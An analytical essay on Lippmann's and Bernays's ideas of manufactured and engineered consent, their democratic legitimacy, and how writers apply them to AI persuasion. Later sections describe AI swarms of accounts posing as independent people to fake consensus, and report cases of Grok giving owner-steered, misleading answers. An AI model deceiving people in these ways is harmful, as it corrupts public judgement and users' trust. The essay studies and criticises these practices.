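# Bernays's "engineering of consent" and AI-driven mass persuasion

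## What Lippmann and Bernays wrote about creating public consent

"Manufacture of consent" and "engineering of consent" are American phrases for the deliberate creation of public agreement. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in *Public Opinion* (1922) that the manufacture of consent could be greatly refined, and that anyone who understood how opinions form could practise it. Edward Bernays's essay *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) used the second phrase for planned, research-based campaigns to win support for ideas and programs. Lippmann (1889–1974) was a founding editor of the magazine *The New Republic* and an adviser to presidents. Bernays (1891–1995), a nephew of Sigmund Freud, helped found the public relations profession. Writers on artificial intelligence have revived both phrases because large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can produce persuasive messages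 cheaply and tailor them to individuals.

### Lippmann's argument

Lippmann opens with an island that had no telegraph cable. In September 1914 its English, French and German residents learned from the mail steamer that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. The residents had gone on treating one another as friends all that time. He thought most people are in much the same position with public affairs. Nobody can know every war and treaty at first hand, so each person acts on a simplified picture of them, which Lippmann called the pseudo-environment. Those actions affect the real environment, which may be quite different. His examples of pseudo-environments range from hallucinations to a scientist's working model, so the term doesn't necessarily imply a lie, and he saw no way of living without one.

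Educated people with access to good information were no exception. In September 1919 some US senators read in a newspaper that American marines had landed on the Adriatic coast under British orders. They first asked whether the story was true, but soon both parties were arguing as if it were, the Republicans to attack the League of Nations and the Democratic leader to defend the arrangement. A few days later an official report showed that the Italian government had asked for the landing.

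Lippmann wrote that "we define first and then see". When facts reach people, he argued, they pick out what their culture has already taught them to recognise and fill in the rest from stock images, which he called stereotypes. He cites an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where the organisers staged a brawl of about twenty seconds and the president asked those present to write reports immediately. Of the forty reports, only one got fewer than a fifth of the principal facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half wrong. Lippmann thought the observers had partly seen their own idea of a brawl. He wanted people to hold their stereotypes loosely and know where they came from, but not to give them up, since nobody has time to look at everything afresh.

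If people act on the pictures in their heads, whoever controls access to the facts can influence what they do. Lippmann's main example is French army headquarters during the battle of Verdun in 1916. When the Germans announced that they had taken Fort Douaumont, headquarters did not know how, so the staff invented a plausible battle and described it in the evening communiqué. German soldiers had actually found a door open and captured the handful of men inside without a battle. Lippmann concluded from such cases that propaganda in the strict sense is possible only when someone can put a barrier between the public and the event.

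Lippmann then applied the point to peacetime politics. He argued that a large public can't draft a policy but can say Yes or No to a choice that a few people have prepared. Those people usually hold the files and attend the meetings. They have to decide which facts to release and in what setting, so "every official is in some degree a censor."

Lippmann comes to the manufacture of consent only after this groundwork, in the fourth section of chapter XV. He had already used the phrase in *Liberty and the News* (1920), which reported a worry that government by consent might not survive while the manufacture of consent remained an unregulated private business. In 1922 he wrote that leaders had always created consent. The art had not died out when democracy arrived, as people had supposed. Its technique had improved enormously, "because it is now based on analysis rather than on rule of thumb."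 The analysis came from psychological research, and modern communications extended the technique's reach. He expected the results to matter more than any shift in economic power. He also thought they made it impossible to keep the old democratic belief that the knowledge needed for government arises by itself in the hearts of citizens.

Lippmann had little evidence for this forecast beyond the war. He described the Committee on Public Information, the US government's wartime propaganda agency under George Creel, which enlisted 75,000 volunteer speakers who gave more than 755,000 speeches. Lippmann believed that the government had very largely succeeded in creating something close to a single public opinion across America. But he stressed how much money, labour and ingenuity this took, and added that no comparable effort existed in peacetime.

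His remedy was a new kind of institution, the intelligence bureau. He wanted one for each of the ten departments in the US Cabinet, with the job of gathering and reporting facts and no part in deciding policy. Its independence would rest on money, tenure and access:

- A trust fund and a sliding scale of appropriations would keep Congress from starving the bureau quietly.
- Staff would serve for life, and only a trial by professional colleagues could remove them.
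- The bureau could examine any paper and question any official.

A central clearing house would pool the results and open them to scholars, apart from some diplomatic and military secrets. Lippmann thought published facts could move officials to act without any campaign. He noted that infant death rates often fell after statistics on them were published, because the figures made the babies part of officials' picture of their town. He also warned that experts enjoy power too, and that unless investigation stayed strictly separate from administration, they would start passing on only the facts they thought suitable.

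### Bernays's procedure

Lippmann wanted to protect decisions from interested persuaders, whereas Bernays was one and wrote from that position. In *Crystallizing Public Opinion*, Bernays (1923) described the "public relations counsel", a professional who interprets the client to the public and the public to the client, and who advises on the client's actions as well as its statements. One of his cases is a New York hotel that was losing bookings because of a false rumour that it would close. A denial would have convinced few people, so the counsel had the hotel re-engage its well-known maître d'hôtel for five years at a striking salary and announce it. By Bernays's account, the cancellations stopped.

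In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) defined modern propaganda as a lasting effort "to create or shape events" in order to influence how the public relates to an enterprise, an idea or a group. He described those who manipulate the habits and opinions of the masses as "an invisible government" and thought an orderly society needed them.

By 1947 the tone was more civic and the method more systematic. Bernays began with an inventory of the channels open to a persuader in the United States:

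| Medium | Bernays's figure |
| --- | --- |
| Daily newspapers | almost 1,800, with a circulation of about 44 million |
| Weekly newspapers | about 10,000 |
| Magazines | almost 6,000 |
| Radio stations | about 2,000, broadcasting to 60 million sets |
| Cinemas | about 16,500, with almost 10.5 million seats |

In addition to these commercial media, thousands of organised groups had their own newsletters, lectures and meetings. Bernays defended using all these channels as an exercise of free speech. He compared the person who plans a campaign to a civil engineer, who studies a site before building a bridge.

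Bernays lists four prerequisites for engineering consent. Three of them are to count the available people, money and time, to learn the subject as thoroughly as possible, and to set objectives. The engineer needs this knowledge of the subject to be "powerfully equipped with facts" before facing any audience. His example of setting objectives is a Red Cross drive, in which the organisers fix the sum and the deadline at the start. He adds that a relief appeal does much better when it names a particular country or locality than when it asks for help for Europe or Asia in general.

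The fourth prerequisite is research into the public, and it takes up more of the essay than the other three. The engineer has to find out what people already believe, what they are ready to do, and whom they listen to. People might get their ideas from bartenders, letter carriers, the comic strip *Little Orphan Annie* or the editorial page of the *New York Times*. Polls and questionnaires help, as do conversations with union officials, clergy, club presidents and editors. The engineer learns from these conversations what the leaders think and which of them will run campaigns of their own. The engineer then changes any goal that the research shows to be out of reach.

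Bernays discusses only the goals of the Red Cross drive, but his remaining steps fit it well enough. The organisers would next choose themes, which he compares to the story line of a novel. Themes must appeal to conscious or unconscious motives, and one for the drive might be a town's hungry children. The organisers would then choose a strategy, which could be a short "blitzkrieg", a campaign lasting years, or a mixture. They would plan tactics only after lining up staff, money and specialists. Bernays warns against thinking of tactics as getting an article printed or an hour of radio time. The parts must interlock and come at the right moment, and an action that slips by one day "may fall completely flat." The copy must also suit its readers, which for the average public meant simple words and sentences of sixteen words.

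Above all, the engineer creates news. Editors want events that break the routine, so the engineer plans them, and the press reports them to far more people than could attend. Group leaders can multiply the effect by staging their own events. For the Red Cross, a union might hold a collection day or a women's club might hold a benefit, and each would be local news.

Bernays says that practice has repeatedly proved the power of certain psychological appeals, but he names no psychologist and gives no results. He does concede that the leaders of organised groups reflect their followers' wishes and, in a democracy, can take them only where they already want to go. An engineer of consent who works through such leaders faces the same limit. This limit is hard to square with another passage in the essay, which includes converting disbelievers among a campaign's possible aims, and even harder to square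 with his 1928 claim that a few people "pull the wires which control the public mind." Bernays did not reconcile these claims in the essay, whose title he reused for a book in 1955.

### The dispute over descent

Well into old age, Bernays used to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he the practice. The media scholar Sue Curry Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, calls this a deception that later historians believed. Stuart Ewen accepted it in a 1996 history of public relations, and a biography of Bernays and the BBC series *The Century of the Self* took it from Ewen. The two men had little personal connection. In 1919 Bernays wrote to Lippmann at least three times for help with a campaign for Lithuanian independence. Lippmann first referred him to two Harvard professors and then replied that he had nothing to suggest. Jansen found no evidence that Lippmann ever read Bernays's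 interpretation of his work.

Jansen's main evidence is textual. Bernays's *Crystallizing Public Opinion* came out a year after Lippmann's *Public Opinion*, and Jansen examines thirteen places where Bernays draws on Lippmann, or seems to, and finds problems in twelve. The first is an invented quotation. Bernays has Lippmann declare that the significant revolution of modern times is the one in "the art of creating consent among the governed." Lippmann actually wrote that a revolution was taking place "infinitely more significant than any shifting of economic power." Bernays then quotes the rest of the passage with more alterations than Jansen reports. For instance, Lippmann's "old constants" of political thinking become "only constants", and the "original dogma" of democracy becomes its "cardinal dogma". These changes don't affect the sense much. Bernays may have copied carelessly or worked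 from another version of the text.

The charge that Bernays reversed Lippmann's criticism is more serious, and Lippmann's text supports it. Lippmann observed that reporters are accurate where somebody keeps a good record, as with share prices or election returns. Elsewhere the facts have no settled shape, and organised groups hire press agents to give them one. Bernays quotes Lippmann up to this point to explain why his own profession exists, but he leaves out a passage shortly afterwards in which Lippmann calls the press agent "censor and propagandist, responsible only to his employers." Jansen also errs here by crediting Lippmann with a complaint about closed channels to the news that he was quoting from the newspaperman Frank Cobb. Lippmann saw the press agent as a symptom of missing public records, which the intelligence bureaus were meant to supply.

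Bernays did learn something from Lippmann, and the 1947 essay shows it better than the book that Jansen examines. Lippmann had explained that news usually begins with an "overt act", and that a good cause is not news unless its virtues "jut right out of the routine of life." In 1947 Bernays told his readers that "the overt act" makes news, and that the test is whether an event "juts out of the pattern of routine." He doesn't mention Lippmann. The two descriptions are nearly the same, but Lippmann was explaining a weakness of the press and Bernays was telling readers how to use it, so there is some truth in the old boast about theory and practice.

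Jansen also goes too far in the other direction, claiming that Lippmann uses "propaganda" and "the manufacture of consent" only as critical terms for practices opposed to democracy. But in the passage on consent, Lippmann speaks of propaganda "not necessarily in the sinister meaning of the word alone." Earlier in the same chapter, he writes more bluntly that where masses of people must cooperate in an uncertain and volatile environment, it is "usually necessary to secure unity and flexibility without real consent." Leaders do this with symbols, such as a flag or a slogan, that focus people's emotions and blur their differences of opinion. Lippmann thought manipulating the masses through symbols might sometimes be the only quick way to get a critical thing done.

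Lippmann hedged this allowance heavily. He said that leaders often imagine the necessity or manufacture the peril, and that the symbol that lets people act together also lets a few "fatten on many." Still, he did make the allowance, which a reader who knows him only through Jansen's account would not expect. It covers leaders in a crisis. He made no similar allowance for agents whom private clients hire to manage the news, and this is his clearest difference from Bernays.

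The opposite distortion, which makes Lippmann an enthusiast for managing the public, owes much to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who with Edward Herman took the title of their book *Manufacturing Consent* from Lippmann's phrase. In *Deterring Democracy*, Chomsky (1991) has Lippmann say that the manufacture of consent had become "a self-conscious art" and a normal part of popular government. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann says this about "persuasion", a word that covers open argument as well as trickery. The substitution has some basis, since Lippmann moves from one term to the other within three paragraphs and writes in his next lines of knowing "how to create consent." But it makes a remark about persuasion in general sound like approval of something worse.

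Chomsky, citing an anthology rather than Lippmann's book, also quotes Lippmann's statement that only a "specialized class" can manage the common interests. He includes Lippmann's condition that this holds in the absence of institutions and education that report the environment successfully, but does not discuss it. Lippmann spent the last part of his book proposing such institutions.

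## Whether engineered consent can be democratic consent

In his 1947 essay, Bernays called engineered consent "the very essence of the democratic process", and his argument for this deserves a serious answer.

### Bernays's moral defence

Bernays started from freedom of speech and of the press, which he held had tacitly come to include a right of persuasion. If citizens may publish an opinion, they may presumably also try to make it convincing, study the audience and hire help. He also argued that every person and organisation, including elected governments, ultimately depends on public approval. Americans reject regimentation, he wrote, but will act on what they read and hear. On this argument, anyone who needs the cooperation of millions has to persuade them. One of his examples is the effort to cut the death rate from tuberculosis, which he expected to take years.

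Bernays also argued that in a crisis a leader often "cannot wait for the people to arrive at even general understanding." He said the average American adult had only six years of schooling, but he didn't think better schools would remove the problem, since even a very well educated society would have time lags and blind spots.

The last part of the case is that leaders with different views compete for public good will, and each can expose the others. In 1928 Bernays described the alternative as committees of wise men who would choose everyone's rulers and clothes, and said that society had preferred open competition. On this view, nobody has to trust any single persuader as long as rivals are free to reply. In *Do The Propaganda*, the newsletter writer Denny Carter (2026) makes a similar case to liberals who find propaganda distasteful, arguing that democracy "must be sold" like everything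 else in a consumer society if it is to survive the advance of fascism.

Bernays wrote that leaders should engineer consent only for "socially constructive goals and values", must not let it replace education, and have a duty to bring about as full an understanding as they can. He also said that public relations counsel should promote only ideas they can respect and turn away clients they consider antisocial.

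These conditions all leave the judgement to the persuader. The leader decides which goals are constructive and the counsel decides who is antisocial, and neither has to satisfy anyone else. Bernays also admitted that demagogues can use the techniques "with as much success" as people with good aims, and that those who don't deserve good will can keep it "long enough to do a lot of damage." His answer was that responsible leaders must master the techniques and outmanoeuvre their opponents. But if the techniques work equally well for both sides, the side with more money, skill or reach will win, and Bernays gives no reason to expect that side to have the better cause.

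### The authorisation objection

Consent is supposed to give a government permission it would otherwise lack. If officials can produce that consent themselves, they seem to be giving themselves permission. The philosopher Joshua Cohen holds that in a deliberative democracy, the authority to use public power depends on free discussion among equal citizens. An engineered majority could have enough votes without any such discussion having taken place.

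Stated this broadly, the objection would also rule out consent that is plainly valid. Every candidate asks for votes, and every surgeon who recommends an operation helps to produce the patient's consent. Nobody thinks the patient's consent is void for that reason, provided that the surgeon told the truth and the patient was free to refuse or to ask another doctor. A persuader's interest in the outcome doesn't invalidate consent by itself, though the persuader's methods can.

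The American philosopher John Dewey took a similar view of elections in *The Problem of Method*, the last chapter of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He granted that majority rule, taken alone, is as foolish as its critics say. Its value lies in the debate and consultation that must come before the count. Politicians modify their views to meet minorities, who accept defeat more easily because they may win next time. A campaign that skips this process can still win the vote, but the vote loses much of its value.

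In *Captive Minds* (2026), the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon strengthen the objection by arguing that manipulation is above all an exercise of power, in which the manipulator exploits mental weaknesses to gain control. They treat it as the counterpart of coercion. Consent extracted at gunpoint authorises nothing. If manipulation also dominates someone's will, consent obtained by it has the same defect, even if the manipulator has told no lies.

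Margalit and Sharon are too pessimistic to help Bernays's critics much, though. Michael Ignatieff (2026) reports in *Mass manipulation*, a review for the *Dublin Review of Books*, that they admit most apparent consent is acquiescence and hope at best for active acquiescence. They also doubt Cohen's solution, because ordinary citizens manipulate one another as readily as demagogues do, and because deliberation needs shared meanings that polarised countries such as Israel and the United States may lack. If they are right, even an election without public relations counsels would fall short of democratic consent. It therefore seems better to treat authorisation as a matter of degree, with engineered consent carrying less of it the more the engineer relies on manipulation.

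### Dewey on what the public can judge

Bernays's argument from urgency assumes the public can't understand in time. Dewey, whose book was partly an answer to Lippmann, thought such assumptions premature, because nobody could tell how well ordinary people would judge until open inquiry replaced secrecy, bias and propaganda. He argued that the public judged badly largely because it lacked the facts. He also denied that intelligence is simply a personal endowment. A mechanic of the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, which Newton could not have done, because the mechanic had inherited better tools and concepts.

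Dewey expected experts to find the facts and the public to judge how those facts bore on its common concerns. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He argued that experts who turn into a separate class lose that knowledge of other people's needs. He called for "the improvement of the methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion", so he did not object to persuasion as such.

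Dewey and Lippmann were closer than the usual picture of a debate between a democrat and a technocrat suggests. Both wanted experts to keep to the facts, but Lippmann's intelligence bureaus served government departments first, whereas Dewey wanted the experts' findings to reach the public. Dewey answered the complaint that hardly anyone would read the findings by saying that presentation is an art, and that good writers could make such material matter to a wide audience.

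The best reply on Bernays's behalf is that Dewey described conditions that did not exist, he couldn't say when they would, and a leader facing an epidemic can't wait for them. Dewey conceded that many readers would think his requirements came close to denying that a democratic public was possible. He thought the public could not identify itself unless local, face-to-face communities revived, and he declined to predict whether they would.

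The reply works for emergencies, but it doesn't justify as much as Bernays wanted. Urgency can justify a leader in acting before most people understand, as long as the leader uses powers that voters have already granted and explains the decision along the way. It doesn't turn the public's compliance into informed agreement, though that may come later. According to Ignatieff, Margalit and Sharon think people usually assent only afterwards to policies that protect their long-term interests. Much of Bernays's work also involved no emergency. The hotel that was losing bookings to a rumour, for example, had a commercial problem, and the public could have taken as long as it liked to think about it.

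### Filters without an engineer

The competition argument has a different weakness, which would remain even if every persuader were honest. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), proposed a "propaganda model" of the American media, in which inequalities of wealth and power decide what becomes news. It has five filters:

- **Ownership.** The dominant outlets are large, profit-seeking firms with wealthy owners.
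- **Advertising.** Advertisers supply most of the income, so an outlet that doesn't suit them struggles to survive.
- **Sources.** Newsrooms depend on governments, companies and approved experts for a steady supply of material.
- **Flak.** Powerful groups punish unwelcome coverage with complaints, lawsuits and threats.
- **Anti-communism.** In the Cold War, journalists could discredit a view by associating it with the enemy.

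No one has to plan the result. An editor can sincerely choose the best story available each day and still produce a paper that rarely offends its owners or advertisers. This is a problem for Bernays, who listed the media to show how many outlets were open to a persuader. If similar firms own most of those outlets and similar advertisers pay for them, causes without money will have access to fewer of them. The model also leaves engineers of consent plenty to do, because journalists who depend on outside material will welcome the ready-made events they supply.

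A defender of Bernays can answer that the filters bias the contest without deciding it. *America Has Entered a New Age of Propaganda*, Jimmy So's (2026) review of *Captive Minds* for *The New Republic*, opens with a case that supports this defence. On July 16, 2026, President Trump used a prime-time address to repeat the claim that the 2020 election had been stolen. Although a president is as official as a source can be, ABC and NBC, both large commercial broadcasters, declined to carry the speech on their main channels, and CBS, another, cut away after about 15 minutes to rebut it. Trump then said that the networks that had not aired the speech should lose their licences, a clear instance of flak. One episode can't settle a claim about general tendencies, but this one suggests that rival voices do check a powerful persuader and may face retaliation for it.

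Margalit and Sharon doubt that competition is the right model for the digital age. They think manipulation now spreads like contamination, and they invoke Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, to argue that shrill amateur opinion drives out professional journalism. Jane Goodall (2026), in *Not many people know this…*, a review for *Inside Story*, objects that many people on social media are well informed and often correct the slant of billionaire-owned newspapers and networks. Her objection seems fair, and it fits Herman and Chomsky's account of the older media better than it fits the idea that journalism was once sound and is now in decline.

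The two philosophers want governments to treat public discourse as a public good, like fair elections. They favour sanctions for disinformation, subsidies for public media, limits on advertising, and giving online platforms the legal duties of publishers. These measures would change the rules of public persuasion, whereas Bernays relied on better persuaders. The July address shows the risk that a president could use a power to punish media companies for falsehood to punish them for a correction.

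### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Each of these disputes depends on how the persuasion is done. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits the person's reasoning, for example by deception. Four questions distinguish the two in most cases, and a hypothetical vaccination campaign shows how they work. Suppose the vaccine is safe and effective, and a health department can either promote it in its own name or secretly fund several "parents' groups" that give the same accurate medical information.

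| Question | In the department's own name | Through front groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the reasons open to inspection? | Yes. The department publishes the trial results and known side effects. | Partly. Parents can check the medical evidence, but not the groups' apparent independence. |
| Does the audience know the source? | Yes. | No. |
| Are the claims true? | Yes. | Yes about the vaccine, no about who is speaking. |
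| Can the other side answer? | Yes, in the press and at public meetings. | Only in part. Critics can dispute the evidence, but don't know who is paying or whom to question. |

The open campaign can use most of Bernays's methods. The department can survey parents, recruit clergy and union officials who agree with it, and time its events for the evening news. An emotional appeal passes the test if it draws attention to a real reason, so the department can show a photograph of a sick child as long as the picture gives a fair idea of the disease.

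In the covert version, the department deceives parents about the testimony. A parent who hears the same advice from three neighbourhood groups will reasonably take it as three independent opinions, when there is only one. The vaccine protects the children just as well, but their parents agreed to it partly because of evidence the department had faked. If a reporter traces the payments, those parents will have a reason to doubt the true claims as well.

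Bernays's conditions would not rule out the front groups. The aim is socially constructive, the client is respectable, and the leaflets may teach parents a good deal. His conditions mostly concern the persuader's aims, but the fault here is in the methods. Although he did not make openness a condition in the 1947 essay, he did see that it mattered. In a 1959 interview, he recommended prestigious sponsoring committees as a way to win support but stressed that he had used them openly.

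Failing the test is better evidence of manipulation than passing it is of fair persuasion. Goodall mentions speakers who flatter an audience with openings such as "We who can see through the lies…". A politician can do this openly, follow it with true statements and take questions afterwards, and still win people over mainly because agreeing makes them feel clever. Margalit and Sharon ask at what point a person's will has come under someone else's control, and Ignatieff finds that line difficult to draw. He also warns against thinking that one's own side persuades while the other side manipulates, noting that Bill Clinton and Barack Obama knew exactly how to move an audience. The four questions help guard against this habit because people can answer them without first agreeing on whose cause is good.

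## How writers on AI use the two doctrines

Bernays's campaigns needed many people, from the interviewers who questioned the public to the club presidents who passed a message on. Writers on AI expect software to do much of this work, but they disagree about who would benefit. Some think persuaders like Bernays will have better tools, while others think power will move to the companies that own the assistants people consult. The philosopher Dan Williams is more hopeful, and thinks language models might do part of the job Lippmann intended for his intelligence bureaus.

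### Better tools for the engineer

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compared digital campaigning with Bernays's work years before chatbots became popular. In *Engineering the Public* (2014), she argued that big data makes the engineering of consent more effective and less transparent. She called the practice computational politics, meaning the use of large datasets and modelling to persuade and mobilise voters, and she described six dynamics behind it:

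- Campaigns can draw on the data that people leave behind in ordinary life, often without noticing.
- They can target individuals, where older campaigns aimed at demographic groups.
- Computational models can estimate things about a voter that nobody has asked, by methods that outsiders can't inspect.
- Campaigns apply behavioural science, which treats voters as less deliberate than older theories did.
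- Digital media let campaigns run experiments in real time and keep whichever version works.
- The firms that own the data or the platforms become power brokers.

Bernays already studied his audience and revised his plans, so several of these changes improve on his methods. The loss of transparency is a bigger change. Opponents can watch a television advertisement and answer it, but a message that only one voter sees is hard to answer or even to notice. Facebook had found in an experiment that telling users which of their friends had voted slightly raised turnout. Tufekci also saw that a platform owner who preferred one candidate could show such a message mainly to that candidate's likely supporters, and it would look like a public service.

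In 2014 people still had to write the messages. The psychiatrist Allen Frances (2026), in *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy*, quotes Bernays's 1928 passage on invisible government and interviews a fellow psychiatrist, Joseph Pierre, about what chatbots add. Pierre says they can replace the staff of a "troll farm", an office that runs fake accounts, and that personal data from social media will make targeting much more precise. He also thinks users tend to accept whatever a chatbot tells them.

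Pierre defines propaganda as misrepresenting the truth for political purposes. Bernays's definition is much broader and covers persuasion through real events, such as a hotel re-engaging its maître d'hôtel to stop a rumour. Pierre's examples are mostly fakes, such as a photograph of an arrested woman that the White House altered to make her look as if she was crying. People can object to such fakes as deception without a theory of engineered consent. A campaign that told each listener different true things would be closer to Bernays, and harder to condemn. Pierre is also wary of sounding like "Chicken Little", since new technologies tend to set off moral panics.

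*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes something closer to Bernays's practice of working through groups. An AI swarm is a group of AI-run accounts that pose as independent people and coordinate what they say. By the paper's definition, the accounts keep stable identities and memories, vary their tone, adapt to how people respond, and work across platforms with little human oversight.

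The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false consensus. A swarm could map the communities on a platform and join each one with accounts that use its slang. The accounts would like one another's posts and spread the same story in communities that rarely talk to one another. A reader would see people of opposite politics appear to agree, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that citizens go by what their peers think more than by evidence. The combined judgement of a crowd can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. The front groups in the vaccination example did the same kind of harm, but there were only a few of them, and a swarm could have thousands of members.

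Schroeder and colleagues contrast AI swarms with the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose human staff ran a Twitter operation during the 2016 US election. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the operation a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to sow distrust, but they think it shows limits of cost and speed that AI could remove. It could equally mean that strangers' posts rarely change anyone's mind, regardless of how many there are or who writes them. Swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African politics, finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous networks to be in wide use.

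The columnist John Naughton, in *‘AI swarms’ are mass-producing credible misinformation. Democracy may get stung*, suggests that swarms may be a new way of doing what Chomsky, and Lippmann before him, called manufacturing consent. The comparison with Chomsky is loose, because Herman and Chomsky's filters need no planner and a swarm has an operator with a goal. Lippmann doesn't fit perfectly either. He thought propaganda in the strict sense required a barrier between the public and the event, as at Verdun. A swarm blocks nothing, and works by adding voices until readers can't tell which are real. Its operator is most like Bernays's engineer, with some differences:

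| Bernays's method in 1947 | AI counterpart | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polls, questionnaires and talks with local leaders | Models that estimate each person's views from data | Partly kind: people may not know that anyone is studying them |
| Copy in simple words for the average reader | Text for each reader | Cost |
| Events timed to make news | Accounts that post around the clock and test variants | Mostly cost |
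| Group leaders who pass the message on | Simulated peers | Kind: the engineer has nobody to win over first |
| One message for a large audience | A separate conversation with each person | Mostly cost: canvassers have long done this on doorsteps |

The change from group leaders to simulated peers matters most, because it removes people who could say no. A union official could refuse to help with a campaign that the official or the members disliked, and an employee who disliked it could talk to a reporter. Simulated union members have no followers to answer to, and an operator who uses them needs few employees. Fake grassroots groups are much older than AI, but when they were expensive to create, a reader who saw a thousand people agree could usually assume that most of them existed.

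### Control of the assistant

Gary Marcus and Damon Beres argued in *The Atlantic* in January 2026 that a chatbot's owner, unlike a persuader with a swarm, doesn't have to reach people who didn't ask for the message, because users arrive with questions. The extract in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots* begins with footage of explosions in Venezuela. Hours before President Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro, people on X were asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, why the United States was bombing the country. Marcus and Beres argue that technology companies used to deliver information and now also shape it by influencing which facts an answer includes, much as Lippmann had said of officials.

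Most of the evidence comes from Grok. In February 2025 it briefly withheld answers about Musk and Trump spreading disinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee for changing the bot's instructions without approval, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Marcus and Beres mention Grok's false details about a "white genocide" and its posts aggressively supporting Musk. According to Tech Policy Press, Grok chose Musk over Jesus when asked which was the better role model, and picked Musk to beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match.

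These cases show that one change to a chatbot can alter the answers millions of people get. Such changes can also be clumsy, and users noticed the odd answers and shared screenshots to mock them. Google had a similar embarrassment when it directed Gemini to prioritise diversity and the model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. An owner who made smaller changes might never get caught, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common hidden steering is.

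Owners may also face pressure from governments. NextDraft's *Q and A-holes* notes that Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy cut ties with a pro-immigration group he had founded, after such views fell out of favour with the Trump administration. The newsletter asks what would happen if the administration disliked an answer from Meta's chatbot.

In *Polarization by Design*, Nadav Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to study what someone with this kind of power would want the public to believe. In the model, "elites" can pay to shift public opinion through schools, television or AI. In each period, the ruling elite learns which of two policies it now prefers, and it can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can first pay to change the level of support, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift. Support then stays where the elite left it, but in the next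 period the elite may want the other policy.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this position either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, which Kunievsky treats as maximum polarisation. The elite does not seek the largest majority it can get, though that might seem to be its goal.

An elite can come out ahead by weakening a majority that agrees with it. Suppose 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the alternative tomorrow. Suppose also that the cost of a shift in support is the square of its size in percentage points, and that getting the policy it wants is worth more than 400 units to the elite. If the elite waits and its preference changes, lowering support to 50% will cost 400 units, so the expected cost of waiting is 200. If it spends 100 units today to lower support to 60%, tomorrow's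 shift would cost only 100 more, so the expected total is 150.

Kunievsky expects AI to make persuasion cheaper, which would lead a single elite to move towards the even split faster and from a wider range of starting points.

When two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power, the rival can also move a divided public at little cost. The ruling elite may therefore push support just far enough from 50% that reversing it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The safe distance Δ is the shift whose cost equals the benefit of the policy, or c(Δ) = H. If the benefit is 400 units in the example above, Δ is 20 points and a majority of 70% is safe. An elite that inherits 65% might well pay to add five points, which would leave the public more united.

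If AI cuts the cost of every shift to a quarter, the rival can afford to move opinion by 40 points, so only a majority of 90% or more is safe. If the cost falls below about a sixth of its original level, the rival can overturn even unanimous support. Kunievsky's numerical results for a long contest fit this pattern. When persuasion is expensive, there are large regions in which neither elite acts and society can stay cohesive, but when it is cheap, even two rival elites end up with maximum polarisation.

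The single-elite result depends heavily on the elite's uncertainty about what it will want later. An elite that will always want the same policy has no reason to weaken a majority in favour of it. Many of Bernays's clients had fixed aims, such as filling a hotel. Kunievsky also assumes that an elite can get any level of support it pays for and that the public never reacts against the attempt. Only the elite in power can persuade, so rivals never answer each other in the same period, whereas Bernays expected them to. In the model, AI makes persuasion cheaper and improves forecasts of which policy the elite will want. Better forecasts give a single elite less reason to divide the public when the elite already wants the policy it is more likely to want later, but more reason when it expects to switch soon. How much AI really lowers the cost of changing minds is a separate question. Polarisation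 here means only an even split, which doesn't require the two sides to dislike each other.

### Chatbots as intelligence bureaus

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on his Substack, Conspicuous Cognition, in March 2026, Dan Williams argues that chatbot companies have good commercial reasons not to steer opinion. He thinks they are competing to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false answers would spoil the product and create legal and reputational risks. He calls language models "a technocratising force" because they shift influence back towards expert opinion. Social media, he argues, had taken influence away from experts and gatekeepers. It helped populists mainly by exposing voters to popular views that elites had marginalised, and by making it easier to mobilise around those views. The South African columnist Chris Roper quotes the essay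 at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026).

Williams also expects chatbots to be better at explaining expert opinion than experts are. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that they can answer each person's question from encyclopaedic knowledge, don't get tired of follow-ups, and don't make people feel looked down on. He keeps the claim modest because most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the media. John Burn-Murdoch has made a similar case in the *Financial Times* with data from a large election survey. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasts his case with reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions.

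Williams says that chatbots are realising Lippmann's old vision of intelligence bureaus "in a form he could never have imagined", as Hvylya reports. In one respect they are closer to Dewey's hopes than to Lippmann's plan, because they answer anyone who asks.

An obvious objection to comparing chatbots with Lippmann's bureaus is that the bureaus were to be independent, with tenure to protect their staff from pressure, whereas chatbots belong to companies that can change their instructions overnight. Roper writes that the public has merely swapped media owners for AI owners, who have no interest in speaking truth to power. As a warning, he cites Google, which has begun testing its own headlines on other publishers' articles.

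Chatbots also lack the right of access that Lippmann wanted for the bureaus. A chatbot can search and summarise what others have published, but it can't make a ministry open its files.

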